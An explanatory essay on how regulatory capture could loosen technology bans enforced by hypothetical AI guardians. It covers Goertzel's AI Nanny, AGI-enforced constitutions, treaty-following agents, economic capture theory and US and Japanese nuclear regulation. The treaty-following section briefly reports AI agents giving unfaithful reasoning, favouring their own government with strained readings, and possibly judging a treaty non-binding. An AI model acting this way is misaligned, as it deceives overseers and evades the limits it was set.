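# Regulatory capture and the loosening of AI-enforced technology bans

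## Bans enforced by an AI system and the body that can change them

Regulatory capture happens when an interested group gets a rule-maker to serve that group's interest instead of the public interest. Scholars have studied it mostly in ordinary government agencies, such as those that license medicines or supervise banks. The same problem could arise in a more speculative setting. Several authors writing about the long-term future have described very capable AI systems that would enforce bans on dangerous technologies.

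An AI guardian is an AI system with that lasting task and the power to carry it out. The amendment body is the people or states entitled to change the guardian's rules. Would-be builders are the companies, laboratories and states that would gain from making or using a restricted technology. They have a reason to win over the amendment body because they want a loosening. A loosening is any change that permits more than before, such as a repeal, an exemption, a new definition or a higher threshold.

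No AI guardian exists, and nobody has lobbied an amendment body of this kind. The only evidence about how such an arrangement would work comes from analogy with human regulators and bans that humans enforce. The analogy could mislead, because an AI guardian would differ from a human agency in how reliably it enforces a ban, which would change the incentives of someone who wants to build the banned technology.

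### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early and unusually concrete version of the idea. He described a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. He argued that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, that governments are too slow to keep watch, and that nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that is safe. He concluded that people should first build a less powerful AI to keep things stable while they worked out how to reach a beneficial Singularity (the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence).

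The ban is one of the Nanny's built-in goals, a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue the other goals. The list also includes strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. The Nanny must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. A follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allowed for a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

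Goertzel's Nanny proposal has almost no amendment procedure. The Nanny is supposed to be open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that it has misread its goals, but the proposal gives them no way to correct the goals themselves. Goertzel considered the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it was too late to undo, and replied only "Oops." He gave a fuller answer to the concern that the developers might install a secret override and make the Nanny obey them alone. He argued that rivals who suspected this would probably capture and torture the developers for the password, which would deter them somewhat, and that an open, international and democratic project would make an override harder to install.

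Critics mostly objected to the engineering. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whose argument LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises, held that a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably keeps humane goals as it grows more capable. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on a post by Althaus (2011), *LINK*, thought the Nanny looked even harder to build, because its designers would face the usual difficulties and also have to get one specific wish right. Goertzel found this implausible. If the critics are right, an AI guardian can be built only after people have learned to make an AI system hold to a stated goal, and by then it will be easier to influence whoever sets the goal than to subvert the system itself.

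### An AGI-enforced constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, asked how long such an arrangement could last. They assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argued that people could then build institutions that pursue almost any goal, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, reduced the argument to a short series of steps, starting with a dominant power, such as a country, company, alliance or world government, that wants to fix a constitution indefinitely.

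Enforcing a ban first requires storing its rules. A written text can be preserved, but it can't be used to settle questions its drafters never faced. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the rules in an AGI that has spent a long time discussing edge cases with the founders, and that later officials can start up and consult. Redundant copies make random damage to the stored data manageable. If each of three copies of a digit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, a majority vote among them is wrong about three times in a million, and further copies shrink the chance exponentially. Redundancy can also protect a calculation of *w* steps using on the order of *w* log *w* steps, which remains feasible even when *w* is enormous.

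Next the founders align the enforcer so that it understands the constitution and aims to enforce it, and they give it power. In MacAskill's version, the AGI might run the country outright, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. In both cases, its duties include stopping anyone from building armed AI systems with other loyalties. Finnveden and colleagues expect aligning the enforcer to be easier than aligning AI in general, because human-level ability is enough and a dominant institution can outlaw its unaligned competitors, which lets it inspect its own systems even if that is slow and expensive. The enforcer of a weapons ban also doesn't need perfect judgment in marginal cases, provided that it stops the egregious ones and rarely interferes with normal life.

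The founders then keep copies of the AGI in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could destroy them all.

The last step is to check for drift, because a working enforcer has to learn, and learning might shift its goals. The institution periodically reloads the original AGI to check its successors. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, two framers of the United States Constitution, and asking them what they meant, with no need for a Supreme Court to interpret the text. For hard cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies, briefing each one differently, and comparing their verdicts. If the verdict depends on the order in which a copy heard the arguments, something other than the rules is influencing it.

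MacAskill notes that two rival countries could do much the same with a treaty if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI systems had the treaty built into their goals. The two governments would then presumably be the body that could amend it.

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about feasibility and makes few claims about likelihood. It presents the arguments about storage and about defence against outsiders as solid. It presents those about alignment and drift as less certain because, although it identifies no decisive objection, it cannot rule out every source of change.

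### A nearer-term version

Both schemes need a concentration of power that does not exist. The law article *Treaty-Following AI* sets out a more modest scheme for AI agents roughly like today's, which take instructions in ordinary language and then act on their own. A treaty-following agent does what its government tells it to do, but refuses any action that would breach a designated treaty.

In the simplest design, the agent writes out its reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes a step. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and considers the plausible readings of each, consulting the rulings of the treaty's arbitral body if there is one. It then estimates how likely the plan is to count as a breach. If that likelihood exceeds a level the parties have agreed on, the agent declines and looks for another route. This design appeals to states because a government could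 credibly assure its rivals that its agents will keep the treaty even if ordered to break it, and the rivals would need fewer intrusive inspections to believe this.

This is only a partial AI guardian, because each state's agents restrain only themselves. Nothing stops a state from using other agents, for example by routing the forbidden work through a different department. The technology is also unreliable. *Treaty-Following AI* reviews evidence that models' written reasoning often misrepresents how they reached an answer, and that training on human approval pushes them towards conclusions their users like. In a treaty agent, that push would mean strained readings in its own government's favour. A sophisticated agent might also conclude that the treaty does not bind it, because it never signed the treaty and has no standing in international law. The proposed fix is a clause naming the agents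 that the treaty covers.

### Why the bans have to be changeable

A ban that nobody could change would be immune to lobbying, but it would also be reckless, because the people who write the first version will get things wrong. Finnveden and colleagues count a very stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values as a possible existential risk in its own right. Technology also changes, so a limit written for one generation of equipment may miss the dangerous machines of the next while still catching harmless ones. A fixed expiry date like the Nanny's is a poor substitute for amendment, since a mistake that people discover in the third year would stay in force for another 197 years.

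Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that an institution could be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They point out that an institution able to prevent every revolution could still let its population change the system by voting. This seems right, but when every other route to change is shut, the ban lasts exactly as long as the body that can amend it wants it to.

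A company can get around an ordinary ban by working in secret, moving to a country with lax inspectors, or paying the fine and carrying on. An AI guardian would close most of these routes, which would change what a would-be builder spends money on. As an extreme case, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one AGI watching each person, and they note that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. They think far lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

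As a hypothetical example, suppose a banned technology is worth $10 billion to a company, and $100 million buys either a 20% chance of evading the ban or a 2% chance of getting it amended. Evasion has an expected value of $2 billion and amendment only $200 million, so the company tries to evade the ban. If an AI guardian cuts the chance of evasion to 0.1%, the expected value of evasion falls to $10 million, a tenth of its cost. Amendment is still worth $200 million, twice its cost, so the company tries to get the ban amended instead, even though the amendment body is no weaker than before.

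This is an inference from incentives, and it has limits. A terrorist group has no prospect of persuading any amendment body, so the guardian simply removes its option of building the banned technology. A powerful state might prefer to stay outside the arrangement or attack it. A builder can also take a course between evasion and amendment by arguing that the ban does not cover its machine. The shift towards amendment should be strongest among builders with a respectable commercial or national case.

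### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Lobbying an amendment body, even successfully, is therefore not in itself capture. They use "industry" for convenience and accept that other interest groups can also capture regulation. The definition covers both laws and their application, and includes influence by any method, including implicit bribes and threats.

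Their target was a habit of inference that they trace to the economist George Stigler, who held that scholars should deduce a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Nearly every rule makes somebody better off, so this method nearly always finds a culprit. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. State an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
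2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest.
3. Show action and intent by the interested group, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of proof for capture and accept that it will miss some real cases. Capture scholars often cite a letter from 1892 that does not meet this standard. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new federal railroad commission alone because it would come to adopt the railroads' views as it aged. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter contains a prediction about the commission but no evidence of what the commission did.

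Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. The public is still better off with a weakly captured regulation than without it, but would do better to scrap or replace a strongly captured one. Earlier scholars worried about firms that use rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite case, in which firms get the rules weakened, corrosive capture. This is the main worry for a technology ban, although an exemption for a single builder would both weaken the ban and keep competitors out, because the AI guardian would still stop all of that builder's rivals.

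The first part of the test is the hardest to apply here. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency strays from its statute. But an amendment body writes the statute, and once it has loosened a ban, the AI guardian enforces the new text faithfully, leaving no gap between law and practice. The new text therefore has to be compared with the founders' stated purpose or an independent estimate of the danger. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when voters have approved it than when an agency does it. An amendment body may resemble a legislature much more than an agency, so capture there would probably be harder to prove.

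Loosening a ban is sometimes correct. Suppose the founders ban desktop machines that print long strands of DNA because they fear that any buyer could assemble a lethal virus. Over the next ten years, laboratories with no stake in the outcome run supervised experiments and find that turning printed DNA into a working virus takes rare skills and bulky equipment, which the AI guardian can easily watch. The amendment body then raises the permitted length. The manufacturers lobbied hard for this change and make a fortune from it, but it is still justified because the risk proved smaller than feared, and so loosening the ban did not move policy away from the public interest.

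Now suppose that the experiments never took place. The manufacturers paid for the one reassuring study and promised jobs to several members of the amendment body, which then raised the limit by the same amount. This is capture, even though the new rule and the profits are the same as in the first case. If the members had merely misread honest data, it would be a mistake rather than capture. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs good evidence about the danger and needs to know who produced it. A ban makes such evidence scarce because nobody may use the technology widely enough to learn how dangerous it is. Those who want to build the technology are also the most eager to pay for the research.

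## Capture theory: why a few large gains can beat many small losses

The public also has a stake in a technology ban, and if the technology is dangerous enough, the public's total stake is larger than the builders'. According to capture theory, the builders can still win because fewer parties share their total. Would-be builders have a concentrated interest, meaning that a few parties each hold a large stake. The public's interest in safety is diffuse, meaning that very many people each hold a small stake.

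*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes the economist Vilfredo Pareto on this imbalance in trade protection. Pareto imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. He thought that person would fight hard for it, the others would resist weakly, and the measure would probably succeed.

### Free riding

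Many social theorists once assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, the idea played a part in pluralist political science, J. K. Galbraith's "countervailing power" and the Marxian theory of class conflict. The economist Mancur Olson attacked it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Olson's argument starts from one person's decision. Suppose someone is deciding whether to give $10 to a campaign to keep a ban. If the ban survives, it protects that person whether or not they gave, and their $10 hardly changes the odds. A self-interested person therefore keeps the money and hopes that others will pay, which economists call free riding. The others reason the same way, so the campaign raises little money even though everyone wants it to succeed. A small group can avoid this problem, because one member may have enough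 at stake to pay for the whole campaign.

Esteban and Ray give two reasons why free riding should get worse as a group grows. Each member's contribution matters less to the result, and if the members have to divide the prize, each one's share shrinks. Only the first reason applies to a safety ban, because one person's protection from an engineered virus doesn't reduce anyone else's.

Olson also claimed that larger groups do worse at furthering their common interests, but the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) concluded that this claim does not survive close technical analysis. Their review centres on goods that cost the same however many people enjoy them. For such goods, a larger population brings more potential donors without raising the cost, and it is more likely to include somebody rich and worried enough to pay. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* also reports laboratory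 experiments in which groups of up to 100 people supplied a shared good as well as small groups did, even though each contribution made almost no difference. These results are less encouraging for technology bans, because the participants knew about the good they were paying for, while most of the people a ban protects would never have heard of the meeting at which an amendment body voted on it.

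### Regulation as something an industry buys

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, Stigler (1971) applied this kind of reasoning to regulators. He argued that industries compete to use the state's power to coerce, which no citizen shares. An industry can ask for cash, barriers against new competitors, rules that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, or fixed prices. It often prefers barriers over cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners.

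Stigler then asked why a democracy would agree to such favours. People vote rarely, and they vote for representatives who stand for many policies at once. Most voters lose too little from any one policy to make learning about it worthwhile. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, and cannot replace their support by winning over everyone who mildly dislikes one favour or another. In return for favours, an industry provides votes and resources, including campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers.

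His main evidence came from trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Stigler compared the states' weight limits with three other figures for each state:

- the number of trucks per thousand people in farming, since farmers wanted heavy trucks
- the average length of a rail journey, since trucks competed with railroads mainly on short hauls
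- the share of highways with a good surface, since heavy trucks would damage the poorer ones

As he expected, states with more farm trucks, longer rail journeys and better roads allowed heavier trucks, and all three factors were statistically significant.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that this pattern has an innocent explanation. Rail journeys may be long in a state because few people live there, and heavy trucks on empty roads endanger fewer people. The load limits in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain this way. Both states allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railroad station but 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more, and so competed with the railroad, even though a truck does the same damage to a road in either case.

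Stigler's other test was weaker. He looked at when each state first required a licence for occupations such as barber or embalmer, expecting early licensing where an occupation was large and concentrated in cities. He admitted that the results were "not robust", and more than half of his coefficients were not significant. An essay in ProMarket adds that he ran only the most basic regressions and did not check whether they held up under other assumptions. Carrigan and Coglianese note that cities may have licensed an occupation early because customers there needed more protection.

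Veterinarians were the only occupation in the licensing data with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and they got licensing later in states with a lot of livestock relative to the rural population. This fits Stigler's view that organised opponents make a favour harder to win, and can weaken, delay or prevent it. By the same logic, a builder would find an exemption from a technology ban hardest to win when the exemption threatened another organised group.

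### Why the winner gets less than it wants

In Stigler's account one group wins the regulator's favour and everyone else pays. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the argument into equations and found that even the winning group should get less than it wants. His regulator tries to maximise a political majority, *M*:

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of voters and *n* the number who benefit. The chance that a beneficiary supports the regulator is *f*, and the chance that a loser opposes the regulator is *h*. The regulator decides how many people to favour, how much money to transfer to them, and how much of that money the beneficiaries must spend on calming the opposition. Larger gains win more support, but with diminishing returns, while larger losses provoke opposition at an increasing rate.

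Suppose that a charge of *t* dollars per sale leaves 100 − *t* sales, so it raises *t* × (100 − *t*) dollars for the favoured industry. The industry would prefer a charge of $50, which raises the most, $2,500. But increasing the charge from $49 to $50 brings in only one extra dollar and still angers customers, so a regulator who cares about votes will set a lower charge. A charge of $40, for example, raises $2,400 and angers customers less. Peltzman showed that the regulator sets the charge below the industry's preferred level even if the industry can organise for free.

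For a technology ban, this suggests that builders will more often get a higher threshold or a narrow exemption than a full repeal. Such a compromise limits the danger if the danger grows in proportion to the number of machines, but if a single machine could start a pandemic, a compromise that permits ten of them protects almost nobody. In Peltzman's model, the regulator holds back only because losers might notice their losses. Voters who do not understand an issue stay at home or vote at random, so they put no pressure on the regulator.

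*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) added that transfers should be harder to obtain when they have a higher deadweight cost, which is a loss that nobody else gains. If a policy takes $100 from taxpayers and delivers $90 to an industry, the deadweight cost is $10. If it delivers only $50, the industry has less reason to fight for the policy, but taxpayers have as much reason as before to fight against it. In Becker's model, a higher deadweight cost weakens the pressure from the group that gains and strengthens the pressure from the group that pays.

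This should help to protect a ban on something very dangerous, because lifting it would harm the world far more than it would benefit the builders. But it helps only as far as the losers can turn their losses into pressure, and Becker's groups differ in how well they do this. People also feel a tax every year, whereas they may not notice a small added risk of catastrophe until the catastrophe happens.

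### Passing a ban and keeping it

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies into four types by whether their benefits and costs are concentrated or diffuse. The last column applies each type to a technology ban.

| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | A new ban protects everyone and costs a few builders their product |
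| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | An exemption enriches a few builders and slightly raises everyone's risk |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | An exemption enriches a few builders and ruins the makers of a permitted substitute |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | A general tax pays for inspections that protect everyone |

Passing a ban requires somebody to rouse the public against a well-organised opponent, which is much easier after a disaster or a scandal. Once the ban is in place, the builders need only a quiet bargain with the amendment body to loosen it. The founders' success in passing a ban is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

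This helps answer a question about capture that Posner raised in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974). If an industry is strong enough to take over an agency that was meant to control it, why couldn't it stop the legislature from creating the agency? One answer is that the industry was just as strong at the start, but the public was paying attention for a while. Posner described how a legislature creates an agency while it cares about a problem, then turns to other problems and supervises the agency less. An amendment body has no other business, so its own attention might not wander, but the attention of voters and of the governments that appoint its members still could.

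### What the amendment body knows and believes

Influence also comes from knowing more than the people who make the decision. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature depends on an agency to learn things a firm already knows, such as its true costs. The agency can keep quiet about an awkward fact it discovers, and the firm has reason to reward its silence. An interest group in the model has more power when it wants inefficient regulation. They measure inefficiency by the gap between what the industry knows and what the legislature knows. In a working-paper version, they add that the group willing to pay the most does not automatically win.

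Under a technology ban, the would-be builder often knows best how its machine might fail. If an adviser to the amendment body learns of a flaw, the builder has much to gain from the adviser hiding it. Laffont and Tirole propose reducing what interest groups stand to gain or lose from the decision, which here could mean taxing away much of the profit from any exemption.

The builders' view can prevail without anyone hiding anything. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak described what he called cultural capture, in which regulators may adopt an industry's views because they see its people as their own kind, look up to them, or move in the same circles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a related problem, "epistemic capture", in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. In epistemic capture, nobody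 threatens or bribes the regulators, but their beliefs are false or incomplete.

An amendment body seems especially exposed to capture because it needs members or advisers who understand the banned technology, and many of the people who understand it best will have spent their careers hoping to build it. Cultural capture is also hard to prove under Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires evidence of intent. An engineer who sincerely thinks a ban is too strict may persuade a former classmate on the amendment body over dinner, without either of them doing anything improper.

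### A worked example

Suppose an AI guardian bans a machine that five firms want to build, and each firm would gain $10 billion if the amendment body lifted the ban. Lifting it would create a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, an expected loss of $100 billion. That is twice the firms' combined gain of $50 billion, so the ban is worth keeping. Shared among 8 billion people, however, the expected loss is $12.50 each.

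Economists often model lobbying as a lottery in which each side buys tickets and its chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. Baik's *Effort Levels in Contests*, first published in 1993, applied this model to groups whose members all share in the prize. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, show how much each side spends and that only the member with the largest stake in each group pays anything.

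To see why, suppose the builders spend *x* in total and the defenders of the ban spend *y*, and the builders win with chance *x*/(*x* + *y*). One more dollar from the builders raises this chance by *y*/(*x* + *y*)². That dollar is worth *v* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² to the builder with the largest stake, *v*, who keeps spending until this value falls to $1. Others on the same side have smaller stakes and would get back less than a dollar for each dollar spent, so they spend nothing. Likewise, the defender with the largest stake, *w*, spends until *w* × *x*/(*x* + *y*)² equals $1. Together, these two conditions imply that *x*/*y* = *v*/*w*, so the builders win with chance *v*/(*v* + *w*).

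With *v* at $10 billion and *w* at $12.50, the public's chance of keeping the ban is about one in 800 million. The builders would need to spend only about $12.50 in total, because almost nobody is spending anything against them. (All five firms tie for the largest stake, so the model settles how much they spend together but not which of them pays.)

The formula includes neither the size of the population nor the total loss, so a public of eight people with $12.50 each at stake would have the same chance as a public of 8 billion. If the expected loss were a thousand times larger, at $12,500 per person, the public's chance would still be only about one in 800,000.

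Suppose one company would lose $5 billion if the ban were lifted, perhaps because it sells a safer substitute. The builders' chance of winning falls to 10/15, or two thirds. They now spend about $2.2 billion and the company about $1.1 billion. The company's stake is a twentieth of the public's, and it may not care about the danger, but it does far more to defend the ban than 8 billion people acting separately.

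The same formula covers cases in which one side manages to act as a single party.

| Paying for the builders | Paying for the ban | Builders' chance |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, $10 billion | One member of the public, $12.50 | Almost 100% |
| One firm, $10 billion | One company, $5 billion | 67% |
| Five firms acting as one, $50 billion | One company, $5 billion | 91% |
| One firm, $10 billion | A state acting for 800 million citizens, $10 billion | 50% |
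| Five firms acting as one, $50 billion | The whole public acting as one, $100 billion | 33% |

A government can turn its citizens' diffuse interest into a concentrated one by treating their losses as its own. But governments might not do this, because the builders would be lobbying them too.

The example covers a single contest, although builders who lose can usually try again. It starts both sides level, whereas a real ban would normally stay in force until the amendment body voted to change it. It also assumes that the body's members have no opinions of their own, so money alone decides the outcome. The example does use the right stakes, however, because Baik (2016), in *Contests with Alternative Public-Good Prizes*, studied a single decision that binds everyone and found that each player's effort depends only on the difference between what the two possible outcomes are worth to that player.

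### When a large group can win

The public's position in the example is hopeless partly because the thousandth dollar of lobbying in the lottery is assumed to be no harder to give than the first. Esteban and Ray think this is often unrealistic. Writing one letter to a politician is easy, but somebody who has already written fifty has to give up sleep or work to write another. When each extra bit of effort is harder than the last, a large group has an advantage because each member can stop after the easy part.

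They proved that if the cost of extra effort rises steeply enough, larger groups have a better chance of winning even when their members have to divide the prize. A quadratic cost, which quadruples when effort doubles, is steep enough. They also point to the old political advice to divide and conquer, which would be a mistake if small groups were stronger.

With quadratic costs in their equation, the ratio of the two sides' chances becomes the square root of the ratio of their total stakes, which are $50 billion for the builders and $100 billion for the public. The builders' chance of lifting the ban falls from almost 100% to about 41%, and the public's chance of keeping it rises to about 59%.

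The true figure for a technology ban is probably between these figures, nearer the builders' end. Esteban and Ray expect the burden of contributing to rise steeply mostly where people give their time or have little money. Rich groups can pay for lobbying, and a large firm can hire its hundredth lobbyist for about the price of its first. Esteban and Ray's model also treats the first moment of effort as no burden, but a person has to find out that the amendment body is meeting and what it is voting on. Few people would spend an evening on that for $12.50. If the story is widely reported, they learn about it anyway, and the 59% looks less implausible. So salience, meaning how much the public notices and cares about an issue, can matter as much as the size of the stakes.

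### How well the theory fits a technology ban

Stigler wrote about firms that wanted regulation, whereas would-be builders want to be rid of it. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks Stigler was wrong to say that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". His example is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. Carmakers opposed it strongly, and the government expected it to cost more than $600 million a year, but officials issued it anyway because they thought it was a good idea. Carrigan and Coglianese make a similar point about consumer and environmental rules that industries fought unsuccessfully.

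These criticisms weaken Stigler's account of where rules come from more than they weaken the worry about loosening. Sunstein grants that industries make threats and promises, and says they mostly do so to argue against regulation, as a would-be builder would. But his examples show that a concentrated interest can fight a rule hard and fail. Statistical studies of many lobbying campaigns are a better guide to how often this happens than a few cases chosen by either side.

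Looking back after 50 years in an essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman thought that capture theory works best on what happens after a regulation exists. By then the industry knows the officials and the procedures, and the officials will listen to it. He was less satisfied with the theory's account of how regulations begin and end, and wrote that "we lack a good theory of regulatory entry and exit". Lifting a ban is an exit, so the theory is weakest on full repeal. It should do better on the smaller decisions an amendment body makes while the ban is in force, such as where to set a threshold or how to define a banned machine.

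Would-be builders also differ from Stigler's firms in what they stand to gain. Full repeal would let everyone build the machine, and competition would reduce the profits, just as new refiners would have taken part of a cash subsidy for oil. A builder should therefore prefer an exemption only for itself. Rival builders might weaken their side by fighting over the exemption, but they could also agree to share it.

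A company whose only product is banned also has no sales to pay for lobbying. It has to ask investors for money, and Esteban and Ray note that lenders are especially wary when they know a borrower will spend the money on lobbying. A large company with other products, or a state, can pay from its existing income. The most dangerous lobbyists for loosening a ban are therefore likely to be rich organisations for which the banned technology would be a sideline at first.

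Some firms would want to keep a ban. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists in the American South campaigned openly for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, while bootleggers, who sold it illegally, quietly supported the same laws because they removed the legal competition. A technology ban could similarly unite people who fear the technology with companies that sell a permitted alternative. The $5 billion company in the worked example is one of these bootleggers. It is a useful ally, but it will change sides if it learns to make the banned machine or if the builders buy it.

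Even a well-organised defender can lose when circumstances change. In 1971 Peltzman served on a government committee that wanted to let American truckers and railroads compete freely. Truckers and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, profited from the existing rules. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most members had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts, and the plan died. By 1975 Ford was president and made the same reform a top priority, and within five years everything the committee wanted had become law. Peltzman attributes the reversal to high inflation, which made falling prices politically valuable, and to the billions that Congress was spending to cover railroad losses. A deep recession could put a technology ban under similar pressure, because voters would have more reason to care about the jobs and growth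 that the banned technology might bring.

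## Nuclear power: reactor builders and the rules they want changed

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States. Nuclear power isn't banned, but a company that wants to sell a new kind of reactor is in much the same position as a would-be builder of a banned technology. It has a large stake in easier rules, while everyone who lives nearby or downwind shares the risk of an accident.

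### Splitting the promoter from the regulator

A 1954 law gave the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, the conflicting jobs of encouraging private companies to build reactors and keeping those reactors safe. In the mid-1960s, researchers working for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill about 45,000 people. The commission withheld the estimate until 1973.

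Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The NRC took over safety the next year, and the job of promotion soon passed to the new Department of Energy. The split was meant to avoid a conflict of interest, according to Camacho's *How the NRC lost its independence* (2026). But NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) explains that the Energy Department kept the power to regulate its own reactors, used mostly for research and weapons work. This exception covered only a handful of reactors until 2025.

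Japan had no such separation, because its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the electricity at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the cooling failed, and three reactors melted down. In 2012 a parliamentary inquiry found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's grounds could knock out all its power. Regulators had told plant operators they did not need to plan for a long blackout, and had then asked the operators to write the justification.

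The inquiry also found that TEPCO had fought new safety rules through the power companies' trade association because the rules would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. It called TEPCO's relationship with its regulators a typical example of regulatory capture. Few cases come closer to passing Carpenter and Moss's test, since the inquiry showed what the industry did and why, and the harm to the public was plain. The inquiry could establish the industry's actions and motives partly because it had the legal power to demand documents.

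Accidents can also lead to rules that the industry doesn't want. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, then made owners improve their control rooms, retrain their operators and prepare for evacuations, all at considerable cost. This fits Wilson's view that an alarmed public can defeat an organised industry. The owners also had their own reason to be careful, because a second meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants. Within months they founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. A start-up has no running plants to lose, so it has less reason to police its rivals.

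### A bipartisan law and a lawsuit

By 2024, both parties in Congress were frustrated that the NRC had spent years devising a way to review new reactor designs (Behr 2025, *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*). Large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed that year. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the Act changed the NRC's mission statement so that regulation "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. The Act's supporters included environmentalists who wanted power without carbon emissions and defence hawks who wanted plentiful domestic energy.

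Some builders wanted to avoid the NRC altogether. E&E News' *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* describes a lawsuit in which the reactor company Last Energy joined Texas and Utah in arguing that the agency had no authority to license some small reactors. Two more companies, Deep Fission and Valar Atomics, joined later. The argument depended on the meaning of "utilization facility", the legal term for the kind of machine that needs an NRC licence. A win would have left every NRC safety standard in place but removed the companies' reactors from the agency's authority. States would probably have regulated them instead.

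ProPublica reports that lawyers who followed the case expected the court to dismiss it quickly because the NRC's authority over reactors is widely acknowledged. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, new appointees pushed the NRC to settle. The career lawyer handling the case left the agency. By that summer, the judge had paused the case at the parties' request so they could look for a resolution, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC's SMR licensing paused until September* (2025).

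### The orders of May 2025

Investors in reactor companies were close to the new administration. ProPublica names Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, venture capitalists who have invested in nuclear energy, among the most powerful people who blame regulators for the shortage of new plants. Andreessen, whose firm has also funded the AI industry's election spending, helped choose staff for the administration. Thiel personally vetted at least one candidate for the government's nuclear energy office. The new energy secretary, Chris Wright, sat on the board of the reactor company Oklo until the Senate confirmed him.

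Leaders of many reactor companies saw drafts of Trump's executive orders on nuclear power and had the chance to suggest edits, according to documents that ProPublica viewed. Trump signed four orders on 23 May 2025. Order 14300 required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, set 18-month deadlines for approving new reactor designs, and reconsider its radiation rules. Trump also told the Energy Department to start a pilot programme for test reactors and to aim for at least three of them to reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026.

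Trump had already tightened his control over the NRC and other independent agencies. Since February 2025 the White House has reviewed their significant rules before publication, and the NRC told Camacho that if it and the White House can't agree, the president decides. In June 2025 Trump became the first president to fire an NRC commissioner when he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat on the five-member commission. Hanson called the dismissal illegal. The White House said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". The two remaining Democrats later told a Senate committee that Trump might fire them too if they opposed him, including over safety rules.

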